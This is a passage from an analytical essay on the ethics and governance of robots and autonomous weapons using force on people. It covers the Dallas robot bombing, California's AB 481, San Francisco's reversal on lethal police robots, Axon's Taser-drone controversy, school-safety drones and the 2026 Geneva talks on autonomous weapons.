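|---|---|---|---|
| Usual target | Missile | Person | Person |
| Sign of a threat | Speed and course | Presence in a forbidden area | Conduct and intentions |
| Others nearby | Usually nobody | A few people | The victim, residents and visitors |
| Time to decide | Under a minute | Often several minutes | Sometimes a few seconds |

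The lobby robot has as good a case as Phalanx only in how little time there is to act. A stabbing can be over in less time than a missile takes to travel 25 kilometres. But the fact that a person would decide too late does not show that a machine would decide well. The crew of the Patriot battery that hit the Tornado, for example, would have done better to wait.

The type of target makes the largest moral difference. Destroying a missile wrongs nobody, so *c*, the harm to an innocent person in the earlier formula, is almost zero, and the gun may fire on quite weak evidence. It needs much stronger evidence if the target could be an airliner. A city might need the public's permission to station robots in its buildings, but nobody has needed it to shoot down missiles, because hardly anyone has a complaint that permission would answer.

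Public calm about these systems is weak evidence that they are justified, since most people have probably never heard of Phalanx. Patriot stayed in service after killing three allied airmen, and it attracts far less protest than weapons that have not killed anyone by mistake. People seem to judge such weapons by their intended targets. The owners of a robot that guards a lobby could therefore face fewer objections if they called it a defence against knives.

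In a lobby, the closest equivalent to shooting down a missile would be a robot that took an attacker's knife and left the man alone. If the robot mistook a birthday guest for an attacker, he would lose his cake knife for a minute. But the man would be holding the knife, and a robot strong enough to pull it away could easily break his fingers.

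## Public decisions to allow or forbid robots' use of force

Navies have not needed the public's permission to shoot down missiles, but police forces, companies and governments that want machines to use force on people have sometimes had to ask for it. The outcomes are a practical test of openness and approval. In the police and school cases, a person controls the robot remotely, so the decisions were only about arming robots. Only the diplomatic talks in Geneva concern machines that select their own targets.

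### The robot bomb in Dallas

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old army reservist, shot dead five police officers at a protest in Dallas. Police cornered him in a college building and tried to negotiate. They then sent in a remote-controlled robot carrying a pound of C4 and detonated the explosive near him, killing him. It was the first time a US police department had killed someone this way, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal (2018). David Brown, the police chief, said that negotiations had failed and that he wanted to end the threat.

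Johnson had clearly made himself liable to defensive force, but it is harder to say whether killing him was necessary. Using the robot spared the police from sending another officer into his line of fire, which is Strawser's reason for using remote machines. But officers who can stay out of the line of fire can also wait longer for a cornered man to give up, unless he can still shoot someone else.

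The transcripts of the negotiations would be some of the best evidence on this point. In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers, and KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reported that the transcripts and other evidence had been withheld. A grand jury decides only whether to bring criminal charges, not whether the police chose the best option or should have robot bombs at all. The chief may well have been right, but the public could not check his account against the withheld evidence.

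### California's law on police equipment

California now requires police to ask before they use such equipment. Its law AB 481, which the governor signed on 30 September 2021, covers remotely piloted robots along with armoured vehicles, tear gas and other military-style equipment. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) summarises the procedure, which works roughly like this:

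1. The police submit a policy to the local elected body. It must describe each type of equipment, what they may use it for, what it costs, which rules and training apply, and how people can complain.
2. The elected body votes. It may approve the policy only if no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and if the policy protects the public's safety and civil rights.
3. Each year the police publish a report on how they used the equipment, any complaints and violations, and the cost. They also hold a public meeting.
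4. The elected body reviews its approval every year and decides whether to renew it.

AB 481 requires public rules, public records and a democratic decision, but it does less to ensure that force is justified in a particular case. The finding about alternatives resembles the necessity condition, though it concerns whether the police need a type of equipment. Even if a city needs a robot, an officer could later use it on the wrong person.

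The law also does not clearly cover autonomous robots. Its list mentions "remotely piloted" vehicles, but a robot acting by itself is not remotely piloted. An armed robot would probably count as a weaponised vehicle, but one that only pushes people might not be covered unless a city added it to the list. Police who already had approval for a piloted robot would seem to need a new vote before letting it act alone, because AB 481 requires one before they use equipment in a way the elected body has not approved.

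### San Francisco changes its mind

San Francisco's police owned 17 ground robots, five of them broken, which they used mainly to deal with bombs and hazardous materials. The city had never approved or prohibited using them to hurt people. AB 481 required the city to adopt a written policy. Aaron Peskin, who chaired the committee examining the draft, inserted the sentence "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person."

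Mission Local (2022) reported that the police struck this out. Their replacement allowed robots to use deadly force only when the lives of the public or officers were at imminent risk and this risk outweighed "any other force option available". The sentence left it unclear whether officers had to try anything milder first, because it is hard to see how a risk can outweigh an option.

On 29 November 2022 the city's elected supervisors repaired the wording. Officers would have to try other force or de-escalation first, or consider these and conclude that they would not work. Only the chief or one of two senior deputies could authorise deadly force by robot. The result was close to the ordinary conditions of imminence and necessity, and the supervisors approved it. A week later they banned what they had just approved. The ordinance and the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes*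 (2022) record these votes:

| Date | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November | Require officers to try or consider alternatives | 9 | 2 |
| 29 November | Let only three senior officers authorise deadly force | 11 | 0 |
| 29 November | Approve the ordinance, with lethal robots | 8 | 3 |
| 6 December | Ban deadly force by robots | 8 | 3 |
| 6 December | Approve the ordinance, with the ban | 11 | 0 |
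| 13 December | Pass the ordinance finally | 10 | 1 |

The ban reads "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." Peskin's first motion on 6 December, which passed 6 to 5, only deleted the previous week's changes. Taken literally, it would have restored the police's original sentence instead of adding the ban. According to the minutes, the supervisors unanimously cancelled that vote and then passed a new motion that included the ban.

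#### The arguments

The San Francisco police presented lethal robots as a last resort against mass violence. After the first vote, the department said in *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) that it had no plans to give robots guns. A robot might instead carry an explosive charge to break into a building and incapacitate or disorient an armed person inside, and the charge could kill that person. In a tweet quoted by The Robot Report, Rafael Mandelman, a supervisor who supported the policy throughout, stressed how rarely it would apply.

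Opponents replied that the police force applying the rule would be one with a poor record. The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* notes that between 2013 and 2021 San Francisco's police were 9.7 times more likely to kill a Black person than a white person. It argues that robots would make this worse, because killing from a distance is impersonal and officers would do it more readily.

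Distance may make it easier for an officer to kill, but an officer at a screen cannot say that she feared for her own life, which is a common reason for police shootings. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the police must meet a stricter standard when they use a robot. The disparity is a more serious problem for anyone relying on the vote. If Black residents bear most of the risk of a mistake, approval from the rest of the city does not make that risk fair, just as 200 contented residents could not make the lobby robot fair to 20 riders.

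Five of the eight supervisors who had approved the policy voted for the ban. One of them, Gordon Mar, had become "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent the policy would set for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). His objection concerned the effect on other cities, so it would apply even if San Francisco's own police never misused a robot.

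#### What the reversal means for endorsement

After the first vote, the police chief thanked the people of San Francisco for their "overwhelming support". After the second, Dean Preston, a supervisor who had opposed the policy from the start, said in a statement titled *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course* that the people had spoken loud and clear against it. Neither man had much evidence of what the public thought, since representatives can misjudge their voters and protesters are not a random sample of them.

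The votes matter more as decisions than as measures of opinion. If killing a barricaded gunman with a robot to save his hostages would have been permissible on 29 November, it would still have been permissible on 6 December, but by then the supervisors had refused the police the authority to do it. The ban may one day forbid a justified rescue. Its supporters accepted that risk because they expected that allowing robots to kill would do more harm overall, or because they did not trust the police to judge when a rescue was justified.

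The first vote did not give the police that authority either, although many headlines said it had. An ordinance also needed a second vote, then the mayor's approval and a 30-day wait. This delay was valuable because the fiercest opposition came only after the supervisors had voted, even though the draft had been in committee since July and campaigners had worked on it for months. Publishing a rule lets people object to it. The residents' association might similarly hold two votes a month apart, since many residents will read the notice only after the first.

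The ban is also narrower than Peskin's original sentence, which would have ruled out all force against people. It covers only deadly force, so it would not apply to a police robot that pushed someone. The supervisors sent a copy of the robot policy back to committee, so they could still return to the subject.

A trained officer steers these robots, and under the rejected policy one of three named people would have authorised each lethal use. A person would have chosen every target, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Sparrow describes, but people still objected. They would probably object at least as much to a lethal robot that decided for itself, though they might not if their main complaint was about the officers. If the supervisors had kept the policy, they would not have been endorsing autonomous force, because nobody had proposed it.

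#### After the vote

AB 481's yearly reports were meant to keep the public informed after news coverage ended. 48 Hills (2024) quotes Preston as saying that the police failed to produce one in 2023. According to the same article, San Francisco's voters had since passed a measure letting the police use some new technology without the supervisors' approval. Voters can therefore choose to reduce democratic oversight, though the state's requirement for annual reports still applied.

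The San Francisco Police Department's *AB481 Annual Report 2025* records that officers deployed only one kind of ground robot that year, a small machine they throw into a building to look around. They used these robots seven times, with no complaints or injuries. The police held two community meetings and received no public feedback at them. People may have been satisfied, or they may not have known about the meetings. In the lobby case, too, the association would learn little about the riders from a quiet annual meeting.

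### Axon's Taser drones

Elected representatives made the decision in San Francisco, while Axon, which makes the Taser, relied on an advisory board of experts. A Taser fires barbed probes that deliver an electric shock. It works only within 25 feet, so police facing an armed person often use a gun instead. In 2021 Axon told its AI Ethics Board that it planned to mount Tasers on drones and robots.

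Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023), in *Axon’s Project ION*, describe what the board did over the next year. It considered one use, replacing a police gun when going near an armed person would be dangerous. It first designed a trial with every safeguard it thought necessary, and only then voted on whether the trial should go ahead. The safeguards included these:

- A human must decide on every shot. The operator may not give the drone a standing instruction, such as to fire at everyone holding a gun.
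- The operator must be at the scene, and cannot fire until a supervisor has confirmed that the shot complies with the rules.
- The public must be able to see a video and a report of each use, and an independent auditor must check any aiming software for racial bias.
- The legislature must authorise the drones before the police use them. One member thought an internal police policy would be enough.

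The first safeguard would rule out the lobby robot, because the rule the association adopts in March is a standing instruction. The other safeguards would give the trial public records, democratic approval and a person to respond to the details of each case. The board still voted 8 to 4 against the trial in May 2022.

The four who supported the trial pointed out that American police shoot and kill over a thousand people a year, and that a longer-range Taser might save many of them. Some of the four considered the requirement of democratic authorisation especially important.

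The majority took this benefit seriously but doubted that the safeguards would work in practice. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality. Policies need enforcement, and legal immunity often protects officers who break them. Officers fired by one agency often find work at another. In Florida, nearly 1,100 previously fired officers were working in an average year. A trial in a well-run city would provide little evidence of how these officers would later use the drones.

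The majority also worried that a milder weapon might lead police to use force more often. Friedman and colleagues cite a Chicago study in which giving officers Tasers raised the use of force by 10 per cent without reducing the use of guns. A British study found 23 per cent more force on shifts with Taser-equipped officers, though the more aggressive officers may have been the first to ask for Tasers. A Las Vegas study suggested that officers used Tasers in place of more severe force, but it took place in a training exercise where nobody was in danger.

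This possibility matters for the lobby robot because the earlier calculation compared a push with blocking or doing nothing, but held the number of encounters fixed. If a guard used to talk drunks out of the building and now leaves them to the robot, some pushes will replace a conversation rather than prevent a broken bone.

The vote also casts some doubt on the three-part claim. On paper the trial met all three conditions, yet eight experts who had spent a year improving it still thought it unwise. It seems fair to reply that rules which officers ignore are not really transparent, and that authorisation for one use does not cover abuses. But then someone must be able to punish violations and take the machine away. The board wanted Axon to have the power to disable a misused drone remotely, and the association could give a similar power to someone who does not live in the building.

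#### The announcement and the resignations

Less than three weeks after the vote, following a massacre at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. A remote operator would disable the attacker within a minute. Under the plan, only a human could decide to use force, and she would have to accept legal and moral responsibility for it. Agencies would publish their policies in advance and record every use. The operator's role seems much like that of the volunteers in Taddeo and Blanchard's moral gambit, except that she would be answering for her own choices.

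Nine of the board's twelve members resigned. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) objects that the plan would surround schools with live surveillance cameras and had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings. Friedman and colleagues add that attackers often wear body armour, which can block a Taser, and that a drone cannot get through a closed door. The board had never assessed the use of drones in schools, and Axon had promised to consult it before making such an announcement.

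Police Magazine reported that Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, paused the armed-drone project and said the announcement was meant to start a conversation. By January 2023 he was talking to teachers, policymakers and the public to increase acceptance of armed drones, according to Friedman and colleagues. Acceptance gained this way counts for more if the conversation can also lead the company to drop the idea. Smith had compared the drones to sprinklers, which hold back a fire until help arrives (The Markup, 2023). However, a sprinkler does not have to identify which person is the threat, and one that goes off by mistake only gets people wet.

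### Drones against school shooters

Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas start-up, has since taken the idea further. It stores small drones in armoured boxes in school hallways. The drones can distract an attacker with a piercing noise, fire pepper balls at him or ram him at high speed. According to WTXL's *Inside the Texas start-up bringing drones to Florida schools*, professional pilots fly them from a command centre in Austin.

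Florida's lawmakers approved $557,000 for a trial of school-safety drones in 2025. That November, the Florida Department of Education's *Guardian Angel Drone Pilot Program Launches in Three Florida School Districts* (2025) named Broward, Leon and Volusia as the participating districts. News4JAX's *Florida approves $564K for school‑safety drone program; state spending tops $1M* (2026) reported that the lawmakers added $564,500 in the next budget. The money in Georgia also comes from a state grant.

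In *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, Blad (2026) reported plans for eight schools in the two states, beginning with a high school of 1,700 students that would have 39 drones. The start has been delayed. The Texas Tribune expected the drones to be operating in three Florida schools by the end of March 2026, but in late August Blad still wrote that the tests could begin that school year. There is no record yet of how the drones perform in a real attack, or how often the pilots would send them after the wrong person.

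Elected representatives have therefore endorsed a trial, but in a weaker sense than AB 481 requires, because a vote to fund drones does not by itself settle when a pilot may fire at a student or what the public will learn afterwards. The arrangement also lacks one of the Axon board's safeguards, since the pilots are in another state rather than at the scene. Using remote pilots makes it cheaper to have skilled people on call, but they see only what the cameras show. A school employee who has picked up the attacker's gun, or an armed guard out of uniform, might look very much like the attacker.

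Students are in a different position from the delivery riders. Most are too young to vote, and they would bear much of the risk from a mistake, but they are also the people the drones are supposed to save. A small risk of being hit by a pepper ball could be worth accepting if the drones work. Since nobody knows whether they do, the case for a trial is stronger than the case for installing them everywhere. An honest trial would report false alarms as well as rescues. School shootings are so rare that eight schools may have none for years, so most of the evidence would have to come from drills.

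### The talks in Geneva

Governments have been discussing weapons that choose their own targets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, appealed for binding rules, as they had in 2023. They warned that the world was close to crossing a moral red line, "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". Their appeal does not ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons (Fortune, *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target*, 2026).

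#### How the proposals treat defence

The appeal doesn't mention defensive systems. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest. The prohibition would apply whether a weapon attacks or defends. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots takes a similar view.

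Under these proposals, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles could stay in service with restrictions, but a sentry gun that shot people by itself would be illegal, even if it only defended a border. This matches the moral difference between the two machines better than a general exception for defence would, because almost any army can describe its weapons as defensive. The American directive's exemption for weapons aimed at equipment makes a similar distinction, and it gives people inside aircraft the same weak protection.

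#### For and against binding rules

In September a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urges governments to turn the text into a treaty within a year. It argues that autonomous weapons risk unlawful killings, bias and a loss of accountability, and that once armies depend on these weapons, they will find them harder to give up. The UN human rights office adds that armed groups and criminals could get hold of weapons that target people.

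Opponents of a ban argue that existing law is enough. Whatever weapon they use, armies must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. Opponents say that using a machine that cannot meet these requirements is already illegal, and that a ban might rule out one that can meet them and harms fewer civilians than human soldiers would. Major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

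This argument has merit, but it assumes that someone can apply the law. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where. Someone who does not know where or when an attack will happen can hardly weigh its harm to civilians. The first UN and Red Cross appeal proposed limits on where a weapon operates and for how long, which would help the person do so without banning accurate machines. A complete ban on targeting people needs a further reason, such as Sparrow's objection from respect or the danger that the weapons will spread.

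#### The outcome

The review conference ended early on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The conference instead told the experts to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and to recommend what legal force it should have. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement that left a treaty possible, while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

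Support for negotiations was much broader than this outcome suggests. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for them. But the convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block what most others want.

The need for consensus would be less of an obstacle to limiting autonomous weapons if the weapons were illegal until governments approved them. Under AB 481, the police may not use a new robot until elected representatives vote for it, so a deadlock prevents its use. In the Geneva talks, a deadlock allows armies to go on using autonomous weapons within existing law, because new limits require everyone's agreement. The association faces the same choice when it writes its rule. If the robot's permission to push people expires every March unless the members renew it, those who doubt the robot can stop it without winning a vote.

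The talks were also less open than a meeting of San Francisco's supervisors. Stop Killer Robots complained that governments had excluded campaigners and observers from many of the discussions. Meeting in private may help diplomats compromise, but it gives people who live where the weapons will be used even less chance to be heard. If the convention fails, the General Assembly could start negotiations without a consensus. A treaty made there would bind only the states that joined it, and the states with the most advanced weapons might stay out.

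The experts' recommendations will probably not cover robots in a building's lobby, because their mandate concerns the law of armed conflict, which does not govern ordinary policing or building security. A government could promise never to let a machine choose enemy soldiers as targets and still let one push people in a railway station.
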